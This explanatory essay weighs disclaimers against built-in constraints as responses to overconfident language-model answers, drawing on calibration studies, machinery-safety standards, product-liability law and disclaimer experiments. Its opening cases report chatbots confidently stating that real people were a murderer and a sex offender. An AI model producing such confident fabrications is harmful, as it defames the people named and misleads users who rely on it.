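# Disclaimers and built-in constraints as responses to AI overconfidence

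## Overconfident answers, disclaimers and built-in constraints

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate fluent answers whether or not those answers are true. A false answer often sounds as assured as a true one, so readers cannot easily tell them apart by their wording. Developers can attach a disclaimer, meaning any text that warns about an answer without changing it. They can also add a built-in constraint, a feature that limits what the system outputs or what a user can do with the output. The choice between them depends on what people do after reading a warning and how many useful answers a constraint blocks.

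A Norwegian case involved both a disclaimer and a built-in constraint. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" Fortune (2025) reported that the reply falsely said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder a third. The European privacy group noyb announced a complaint against OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, in *AI hallucinations* (2025). It said the chatbot "confidently" made up the story but correctly gave the number and sex of Holmen's children and his home town. OpenAI was already showing users a notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that they should "check important information". It later made ChatGPT search the web when someone asks who a person is, and the murder story stopped appearing.

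Holmen didn't need a disclaimer to know the story was false, but other people don't have that advantage. CKOM, a Canadian news outlet, reported that a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google AI summary falsely described him as a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised. Search Engine Journal noted that Google warns in its help documentation that AI responses may include mistakes, but people can read search results without ever opening that documentation.

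### Overconfidence and calibration

An answer is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its chance of being correct warrants. A single answer is rarely enough to show overconfidence, since claims made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten. Researchers therefore measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, across many answers. When calibration is good, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

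Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and seven are right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it had given each answer 70% confidence, it would have been calibrated, though no more accurate.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured this gap for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Write $p_i$ for the probability the model states for answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average gap over $n$ answers is

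$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive $G$ means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. In the example $G = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$. Overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others can cancel out in $G$, so the main measure in *ConfidenceBench* is the Brier score, which squares each difference before averaging:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The ten answers score 0.25 at 90% confidence and 0.21 at 70%, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average.

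Five of the 15 models did worse than that guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was instead underconfident in all four question categories.

Newer models show a similar spread. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions from a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported an average confidence of 98.5% but was right 82.9% of the time. In its most confident answers, Anthropic's Fable 5 came within a point of perfect calibration, but it was about five points overconfident when the folder also held irrelevant documents. The test had only 41 questions, each run three times, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Sánchez still found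 confident errors under every scoring method tried, though their share varied.

Overconfidence also depends on how difficult the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on logical reasoning and on spotting fabricated claims, but underconfident on an easy version of another task, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. The models' confidence changed too little as the questions got harder.

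Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to doubt. A model that puts 70% on each of ten answers and gets seven right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the three errors. For that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. In the first of Sánchez's two conditions, GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence between 90 and 100 on all 123 answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested one narrow task, judging which answer a seventeen-year-old wrote, and found that for five of six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The broader tests in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* did show a strong link between confidence and accuracy, so warnings based on a model's confidence will be more reliable on some tasks than on others.

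Readers also trust chatbot answers too much. In a 2025 study led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, participants consistently overestimated how likely ordinary chatbot answers were to be right, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length added no accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025).

### What each response changes

The responses to overconfidence form a range, from a line of text that never varies to a system that keeps some answers back.

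| Response | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | A fixed line under the chat box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes" | The page around the answers, identically for all of them |
| Disclaimer in the reply | A closing sentence that advises the reader to verify | The text next to the answer |
| Answer-specific cue | Highlighting on doubtful words, stated uncertainty, a source link | The signal the reader gets about this particular answer |
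| Interface that demands effort | An argument from which the reader must work out the recommendation | What the user has to do before using the answer |
| System that withholds or restricts | No answer when confidence or evidence is too low | Whether the answer reaches the user |

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, built three of these interventions on GPT-4o and tested them on 400 people who answered law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. The disclaimer was one sentence at the end of every reply, beginning "Remember to verify this information". The answer-specific cue coloured words red if the model had assigned them a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities concern the choice of word, so a low one may mean only that a synonym would have done as well. The version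 that required effort from users gave an argument for one of the multiple-choice options without naming it, or set out the steps of the bean estimate without the final calculation.

The measures in the middle of the table combine text and design, because the reader sees text but someone had to design the system that decides when it appears. A fixed sentence needs almost no engineering, but colouring the doubtful words requires a system that records probabilities as it writes. So does a phrase such as "I am not sure the answer is A", which Steyvers's team tied to the model's internal confidence.

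Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) divide the responses differently in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false AI output. System-side responses improve the information before anyone sees it, while user-side responses shape what people do with it. Even under this division, a single product can combine both kinds. A system that retrieves documents to ground its answers can also display links to those documents, and Blanchard and colleagues count the retrieval as system-side and the links as user-side.

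The classification affects how widely an experiment's results apply. If a general warning fails, that is evidence against fixed notices but little evidence about warnings that appear only on doubtful answers. Success with these selective warnings would support the case for design as much as the case for disclosure.

### From doubt to action

The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says in Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to read more critically. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). They also split verification in two, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error. A warning that works by prompting people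 to check can therefore stop someone acting on a wrong answer only if they doubt the answer, try to check it, find the error and then act on what they found.

A warning can fail most readers even when at least half of them get through each step between reading it and dropping a wrong answer. Suppose a warning makes half of its readers doubt a wrong answer, half of the doubters check it, 60% of the checkers find the error, and 90% of those drop the answer. The warning then works for $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 13.5\%$ of readers.

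The Holmen story shows how the third step can fail. A stranger who doubted the story and looked up the home town and the number of children would have found both correct, and might well have stopped checking.

People can also reject an answer without checking it, which protects them from wrong answers but makes them miss out on correct ones.

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI system after a warning, but their answers don't establish what they will do. Over-reliance is the act of following AI advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, distinguish it from trust, a state of mind, and note that the two do not rise and fall together. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still use its answer to save time or effort. Blanchard and colleagues cite an intervention that raised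 skepticism toward AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of the specific false claims people read. In another experiment they cite, users of an AI search tool reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

Lower reliance after a warning doesn't necessarily mean that people found the errors. They may have rejected more answers overall, including correct ones. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly.

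### Measuring reliance

To tell those two apart, Bo and colleagues had each participant answer a question alone, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. They calculated two rates, using only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, because keeping an answer that already matches the advice doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. Advice counts as good if following it would improve on the first answer, and as bad otherwise, so following the advice from one wrong answer to another counts as over-reliance.

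The share of good advice that people follow, which Bo and colleagues call relative LLM reliance, is

$$\text{RLR} = \frac{\text{good advice followed}}{\text{good advice followed} + \text{good advice rejected}}$$

The share of bad advice that people reject, relative self-reliance, is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{bad advice rejected}}{\text{bad advice rejected} + \text{bad advice followed}}$$

A low RSR means over-reliance. A low RLR means under-reliance, the rejection of advice that was right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high. The appropriate reliance ratio combines them:

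$$\text{ARR} = \frac{\text{RLR}}{1 - \text{RSR}}$$

Since $1 - \text{RSR}$ is the share of bad advice that people follow, ARR compares the rate at which they accept good advice with the rate at which they accept bad advice. An ARR of 1 means they accept both at the same rate, and an ARR above 1 means they show some ability to tell the two apart.

An invented example shows why one rate is not enough. People disagree with an AI system in 200 cases. The system's advice is good in 100 of them and bad in the other 100, and whenever it is bad, the person's first answer was right.

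| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | RLR | RSR | ARR | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 120 |
| Warning that makes people reject more of everything | 60 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 115 |
| Warning that helps people spot errors | 78 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 1.73 | 133 |

Both warnings cut over-reliance from 60 cases to 45, so they look equally good if over-reliance is the only measure. But people who see the blanket warning are no better at telling good advice from bad. They reject 15 more pieces of bad advice and 20 more pieces of good advice, and end up with fewer right answers than people who saw no warning. Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern with real participants. The interventions they tested mostly lowered useful reliance along with over-reliance, though the plain disclaimer did better on one of the two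 tasks.

ARR can also mislead when used alone. People who follow only 10 of the 100 good pieces of advice and 2 of the 100 bad ones reach an ARR of 5 but get only 108 answers right, the lowest total so far. The blanket warning's effect on the number of right answers also depends on how often the system is right. Bo and colleagues deliberately showed good and bad advice equally often. If 180 of the 200 pieces of advice were good, the warning would lower the number of right answers from 152 to 119.

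The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake can change this conclusion. With the even split in the table, the blanket warning is worth having if following a bad piece of advice does over a third more harm than missing a good one. That is easy to believe for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation.

These measures suit a single question with a single piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that real use involves many exchanges and answers that may be partly right, which makes it hard to count how often people follow or reject advice.

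The same calculation applies to built-in constraints. Suppose a system withheld a quarter of its answers at random, and people kept their own first answer whenever it did. They would follow 60 pieces of good advice and 45 of bad, and finish with 115 right answers, the same number as under the blanket warning. Withholding leads to more right answers than that only if the system withholds its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones.

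## Why safety engineers put design before warnings

Engineers had to choose between warnings and built-in constraints long before chatbots existed. Under the ranking they use, called the hierarchy of hazard controls, designers should first try to remove a hazard, then guard people against any hazard they can't remove, and only then warn about any remaining risk.

### Remove, guard, warn

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out this ranking in ISO 12100, its general standard for machinery safety. In a draft of the next edition, ISO (2025) tells designers to apply three steps in order: inherently safe design, safeguarding, and information for use.

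A commercial meat grinder, for example, uses a turning screw to push meat through the machine. With inherently safe design, the manufacturer changes the grinder itself, for instance by making the feed opening too narrow for a hand. With safeguarding, the manufacturer leaves the opening wide but covers it with a guard. The guard might be fixed, so that it comes off only with tools, or interlocked, so that the machine can't run while the guard is open. Information for use means labels, manuals and training, such as a sign about keeping hands out.

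ISO ranks the steps by how reliably they work in practice. Features inherent to a machine are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be defeated and users may not follow instructions. For example, a narrow opening protects even a tired worker who has never seen the warning label. ISO (2003) gave the same reason for the ranking in an earlier edition.

In one accident with a Hobart grinder, both the guard and the warning failed. Waldimir Romero, the plaintiff in *Romero v. ITW Food Equipment* (federal district court, Washington, D.C., 2013), had learned the job by watching a co-worker, who took off the feed pan that served as the guard because greasy chicken was easier to process without it. Romero put a bowl on the interlock's plunger so that the machine would run with the pan off, and the feed screw pulled in his hand. The manufacturer had issued a warning label for that model,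 but this machine had none. A label might not have helped, since Romero testified that he already knew it was dangerous to reach into the cylinder.

ISO also requires designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Ignoring a label is highly predictable, so designers have to plan for it.

The ranking has limits. ISO asks for the greatest practicable reduction in risk and accepts that some risk always remains. It also ranks safety above a machine's ability to do its job, but it defines harm as injury or damage to health. That priority is harder to accept for a chatbot whose typical mistake is a wrong date than for a meat grinder.

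### A warning does not excuse the design

American product-liability law contains a similar principle. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability is a 1998 summary of that law. Many judges follow the Restatement, though it does not bind them. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

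Under comment l to that section, a seller must adopt a safer design, rather than just warn, if the design is reasonable and a warning would leave much of the risk in place. The drafters reasoned that a warning may not reach users, and that users may not pay attention or may lack the motivation to obey. They wrote that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". In their example, a worker loses his balance on the back step of a garbage truck and the compactor severs his foot. The truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but the warning can't prevent him from slipping.

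In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court followed comment l by five votes to four. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. Its label had a picture of a worker thrown into the air and an instruction never to use that size of rim. Martinez, who thought the rim was 16 inches, followed none of the label's precautions. His family argued that a stronger wire in the edge of the tyre would have prevented the explosion, and did not claim that the label was inadequate. An expert for the manufacturer testified that on a mismatched rim the existing wire could break at 60 pounds per square inch, while the stronger one would hold until at least 130. Some competitors had used the stronger wire since the early 1980s. The court upheld the family's award.

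The majority said this did not make warnings irrelevant. A jury weighs them with other factors, and the injured person must show that a safer design existed and that its safety benefits would foreseeably outweigh its costs, including any loss of usefulness. Under comment l, adequate warnings are normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. The EU's AI Act similarly puts design before information for high-risk AI systems. For overconfident AI, much of the dispute is about whether a workable safer design exists.

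The label in the tyre case may also have prevented some accidents. The manufacturer said that 33 of the 34 other lawsuits it had faced over the same mismatch involved tyres without the picture warning, though that may only be because few tyres had the picture.

### How well warnings work outside AI

In the psychologist Michael Wogalter's model, a warning works only if it passes through several stages in the reader: attention, comprehension, belief, motivation and behaviour. Someone using a solvent has to notice the label, understand that the fumes are harmful, believe it, care enough to fetch a mask, and put the mask on.

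Putting on the right mask protects the solvent user, but checking an AI answer protects people only if they also find the error.

Argo and Main (2004) combined 72 effect sizes from 39 papers on warning labels and found that more conspicuous labels worked better. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), by Mostafa Purmehdi and three co-authors, combined 243 effect sizes from 66 papers. In that analysis, results differed between labels that urge people to cut down or stop, like those on cigarettes, and labels about safe use, like those on chemicals.

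| Outcome | Labels that urge people to cut down or stop | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The doctoral thesis *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) reports the same analysis in more detail. Across all outcomes, having a label rather than none had an effect of 0.24, expressed as a correlation. If half the people saw a label and half of everyone responded in the desired way, 62% of those with the label would respond that way, compared with 38% of those without it.

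Such averages make it hard to claim that warnings do nothing. In *Sugary drink warnings*, Grummon and Hall (2020) reviewed experiments from several countries and also concluded that these labels can change behaviour across a population. A meta-analysis described in UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* found no sign that the warnings pushed people towards cigarettes.

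But the effects vary widely around these averages. Purmehdi estimates that a particular study's true effect on behaviour might fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.88, so some warnings may well make behaviour worse. The behaviour category also includes intentions, such as plans to buy a product or quit smoking, and people don't always do what they intend. The range of products is also narrow, with cigarettes accounting for 104 of the effect sizes, chemicals for 50 and alcohol for 28.

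An AI disclaimer doesn't clearly fit into one column of the table. "Check important information" reads like a safe-use label, since it asks people to take care rather than stop using the product. Purmehdi suggests that safe-use labels do better partly because the danger is credible and usually immediate. A wrong answer from a chatbot, unlike a splash of industrial cleaner, may do no visible harm for months. Checking also takes time, and Purmehdi cites work by Laughery and Wogalter in which people weigh the burden of obeying a warning against the benefit. An AI disclaimer could therefore have a smaller effect on behaviour than 0.39.

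### Repetition and disclosure

People pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. It is a bigger worry for AI disclaimers than for the label on a tin of solvent, because people who use a chatbot every day may see the same notice thousands of times.

The most direct evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings comes from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days.

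The same team then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw privacy warnings when they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings less and less. When the warnings looked different each time, compliance fell more slowly and was still high after three weeks. Habituation is therefore a stronger argument against a fixed line of text than against warnings in general.

The evidence on product labels is less clear. Purmehdi found a small positive effect of more frequent exposure (0.12) that was not statistically significant, and noted that the available studies covered only very low or very high frequencies. Labels also did not become measurably less effective over the decades the studies span. Security warnings differ from AI disclaimers, too, because they usually interrupt people and require a click. People may stop seeing a line under a chat box even sooner, or may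 never have looked at it.

Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high, and those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not. The people they advised discounted the advice, but by too little, so they ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

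The company that writes a chatbot's disclaimer is a closer parallel to the advisers than the chatbot is. A notice under its answers does not make a chatbot start exaggerating, but the company could treat the notice as permission to spend less on accuracy. The experiment involved individual advisers with money at stake, so it is still unclear whether AI companies behave this way.

### The design-first argument for AI

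Several authors make parts of the engineers' argument for AI. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. People act on some wrong AI answers because those answers look like right ones.
2. A disclaimer leaves the wrong answer in place, so it protects only people who notice it, check the answer and find the error.
3. Many people do not get that far, and fewer do so as the notice becomes familiar.
4. A built-in constraint depends less on the user's attention.
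5. Developers can build constraints that stop many wrong answers without blocking too many right ones.
6. Developers should therefore use such constraints first and keep disclaimers for the errors that remain.

The first premise appears in Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for product teams. Microsoft attributes over-reliance mainly to design that makes errors hard to spot, which makes the product's designers responsible. It still lists disclaimers among the possible remedies, but cautions that many remedies can backfire. For example, source links can make people trust an answer more just by being there.

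Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, argues that disclosures are subject to "banner blindness", the tendency to overlook something that stays visible on a screen. Subramanian, a product designer, is writing about the emotional harm companion chatbots can do. The article opens with a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The site had a notice that everything its characters said was made up. People in that position may already know that they are talking to a machine, so a reminder gives them no new information. A warning is more useful for wrong answers, because the user may not know that there is anything to doubt.

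Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full argument in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI*. They contend that even the most reflective user can't make up for a model that doesn't track its own reasoning. They propose a control loop that would detect instability while the model is writing and adjust the output, along with aids for the user, such as cues about uncertainty. But they concede that the internal signals the loop would need are hypothesised and not yet validated, so the paper makes a case for building the constraint without showing that it works.

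The comparison with machinery is also weaker than it looks. Making a model more accurate comes closest to removing the hazard. A system that withholds doubtful answers is a guard, because the model can still produce falsehoods and something else has to catch them. ISO claims lasting protection for inherently safe design, but warns that guards fail. A grinder's builder knows where the worm is, while an AI developer has to predict which answers will be wrong. If those predictions are poor, the system will block good answers and let bad ones through. Users who keep losing good answers may switch to a chatbot that withholds fewer answers, much as Romero's co-worker took off the feed pan because it got in the way.

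### The case for warnings

One advantage of warnings is that they cost little. Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a set of teaching materials, describes them as "exceedingly inexpensive to adopt", so even a small benefit can justify them. The same text notes that too many warnings may numb or confuse people. Warnings also save the developer money, but following them takes users time. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and each check takes three minutes, someone who checks every answer will spend an hour, on average, for each error found.

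A second advantage of warnings is that they leave the choice to the user. Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that can sometimes prevail over safety, including the option of buying something cheaper but less safe. *Efficient warnings* makes a related case for governments that inform people about risks instead of regulating them. A single rule for everyone makes little sense when people have to avoid a risk themselves. A pharmacist who wants a quick reminder of a drug's side effects can judge the answer without help, and a system that refuses all drug questions takes that option away. The argument is weaker for a general warning. People can choose well only if they know something about the risk they face, and a notice that is the same for every answer doesn't help them identify which one to doubt.

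Warnings also cover uses that no designer foresaw: one sentence under a chat box applies to questions about mushrooms, tax law and the neighbours. The web search that OpenAI added after ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen helps more than a notice when someone asks who a person is, but it doesn't help with a question about mushrooms.

The most serious objection to the design-first argument is that a general-purpose system has no single hazard to remove. Under ISO's method, designers first set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, and only then look for hazards. The maker of a general chatbot can't list its uses and misuses with any confidence. Even whether an output is a fault depends on the use, since a convincing story about events that never happened would be a serious error in a biography but could be what a novelist asked for. The objection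 is much weaker for a product with one job, such as a tool that answers questions about a hospital's drug list. Its developers know what it is for, what a wrong answer looks like and which documents should support a right one.

### What needs testing on AI users

Most of the premises are empirical, and studies of cigarettes, solvents and security pop-ups can't settle whether they hold for AI. Trials of general warnings have to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance. Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks to detect habituation, because a one-session trial tests the notice only while it is new. Trials of constraints have to measure how many wrong and right answers the constraints block, ideally among people who can work around them or use another product.

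Deciding how many right answers are too many to lose is a value judgment, because it depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

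## Experiments on general warnings that AI can be wrong

In a randomised trial of a general warning, everyone gets the same kind of AI advice but only some people see the warning. Researchers have run such trials on medical students, computer science students and paid online participants, and the results seem to conflict. Medical students took ChatGPT's advice about as often with a warning as without one. But people answering law-school admission questions became better at telling good advice from bad when a disclaimer followed each reply.

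### ChatGPT's own notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read feedback under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other, and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

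The rate of changed diagnoses was 15.3% without the warning and 15.9% with it. Kıyak and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. This ratio compares the odds of switching (the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching) with and without the warning, and a value of 1 would mean that the warning made no difference.

That interval is wide enough to include both a halving and a doubling of the switching rate. Starting from 15.3%, an odds ratio of 0.46 gives a rate of about 8%, and one of 2.59 gives about 32%. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 10% requires about 680 independent decisions in each group. This trial had about 280 in each if the groups were equal in size, and three decisions by the same student are not independent.

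Each case was also deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so whether a student switched diagnoses does not show whether they accepted or avoided an error. The trial measured how often students took advice but not how often they accepted wrong advice, so its results can't be used to calculate over-reliance or under-reliance.

Kıyak and colleagues put the result down to a "behavioural floor": the students gave ChatGPT so little credence that a warning could hardly lower it. They base this on the weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their first answer towards the advice:

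$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who first guesses 300, gets the advice 500 and settles on 400 has a weight of advice of 0.5. In a choice between two diagnoses, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so the average is the share of answers that changed. The students' average was 0.15, against 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. They were reluctant to follow ChatGPT, but a warning could still have lowered the 15% figure, and the trial was too small to detect a modest drop. The warning may have made students who kept their first diagnosis more likely to explain why they disagreed with the AI, as 60% of those who saw it did so, compared with 51% of those who did not see it (p = .059).

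Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same two-sentence ChatGPT disclaimer on readers of a misleading article. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone, and edited it to 529 words. In the first experiment, 603 American adults read this article or an unrelated one about a radio host. One group saw the disclaimer after the misleading article. After a one-minute word puzzle, all participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the economics, and then their trust in AI-generated information.

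The misleading article shifted people's views, and the disclaimer did not significantly reduce its influence. The disclaimer also did not significantly lower trust in AI, but the evidence on trust is weak. In a Bayesian test, the trust ratings were only 1.57 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

Another group first read a stronger warning, a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems learn from biased human data and can't tell accurate from inaccurate content when they write. These readers trusted AI-generated information less in general, but the article still influenced their reasoning. A second experiment found the same result. It also found that correcting the article's specific claims reduced its influence, but only the passage and the correction together eliminated it.

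*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) likewise found, in a trial with 500 people, that a risk message lowered trust in chatbots but did not make people more confident about when to rely on them. The economics article was a hard test for a disclaimer, though, because its claims were contested policy opinions that readers could not settle during a ten-minute survey, and because the disclaimer appeared only after they had read all the claims.

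### A reminder inside the reply

Of these trials, only the experiment by Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with other changes to the same answers. After exclusions, it had 397 participants, about 100 in each of four groups. Each person answered two law-test questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars, both before and after seeing the AI's advice, and could earn a small bonus for correct answers.

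On the law questions, people who saw the disclaimer rejected 56% of bad advice, compared with 44% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the good advice, 71% compared with 66%. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but together they raised the appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). The ARR is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

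In the bean estimates, people could move part of the way towards the advised number, so Bo and colleagues needed a different definition of following advice. They used three thresholds for the weight of advice: above 0.01 (any real movement), above 0.5 (more than half way) and above 0.99 (almost all the way). In the table, which gives the results for every group, RLR is the share of good advice that people followed and RSR is the share of bad advice that they rejected. Bold figures differ significantly from the control group's.

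| Task | Measure | Control | Disclaimer | Doubtful words highlighted | Answer left for the user to work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions | RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | **0.62** | **0.63** |
| | ARR | 1.17 | **1.62** | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Beans, any movement | RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | **0.67** |
| | RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | **0.43** |
| | ARR | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
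| Beans, over half way | RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| | RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | **0.55** |
| | ARR | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Beans, almost all the way | RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | **0.30** | 0.34 |
| | RSR | 0.68 | **0.79** | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | ARR | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

On the law questions, highlighting and the unstated answer both led people to reject more bad advice than the disclaimer did. People in these two groups also followed good advice less often than the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant. On the bean estimates, many people seem to have ignored the advice when they had to finish the calculation themselves, and highlighting made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full. The disclaimer helped people reject bad estimates only at the strictest of the three thresholds, and it did not significantly raise ARR at any of them.

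The table contains 36 comparisons with the control group. If none of the interventions had any effect, about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eight were, so the interventions very probably had some effect. The evidence for the disclaimer is weaker, because it accounts for only two of the eight. Its best result was p = .04, but a standard correction for just the three ARR comparisons on the law questions would require a p-value below about .017. Bo and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards, but they describe no correction for the number of tests.

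The disclaimer also did not detectably increase the share of correct answers. Across all groups, that share rose from 36.0% before the AI's advice to 46.1% after it on the law questions, and no intervention differed significantly from the control. Someone who always picked the better of their own answer and the AI's would have reached 62.1%. Appropriate reliance did not always produce a correct answer, partly because most first answers were wrong. A person who keeps a wrong answer and rejects a wrong answer from the AI counts as relying appropriately, but still gets the question wrong.

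The disclaimer did have a useful effect on confidence. On the law questions, only the disclaimer group gained less confidence from following the AI's bad advice than from following its good advice. The disclaimer also added little reading time, whereas people who had to work out the answer spent nearly twice as long on the bean advice, relative to their first attempt, as the control group did. People who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

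Bo and colleagues used a disclaimer to tell participants to verify the information, but asked them not to use outside sources, so any benefit must have come from rethinking the question. A disclaimer might help more where people can look things up, or it might help less, because checking takes effort that a short experiment doesn't require.

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024), Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested disclaimers in a university course on databases, where 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks. The students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a reminder about its limitations, such as advice to double-check the analysis.

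The tutor did poorly on this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The loss was 0.05 marks with disclaimers and 0.14 without them (p = .06). Students who saw disclaimers changed slightly fewer of their selections, 1.04 compared with 1.26 (p = .19). Neither difference is statistically significant, so the data don't establish the paper's claim that disclaimers improved performance. The paper describes the experiment as a pilot. Because the tutor's advice was often bad, the experiment also can't show whether disclaimers would have discouraged students from following good advice.

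Students with disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = .03), which may mean they explained their questions more carefully. In their comments, students asked for citations, links to course material and guarantees of reliability. One student wanted any mistakes in an exam to be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

### Errors that people could spot for themselves

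Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task in which participants could see the AI's errors for themselves, unlike problems in database locking or law-school logic, where even a suspicious reader may be unable to find the mistake. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples into positive and negative according to whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI system recommended a label for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on 10, all of which had the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

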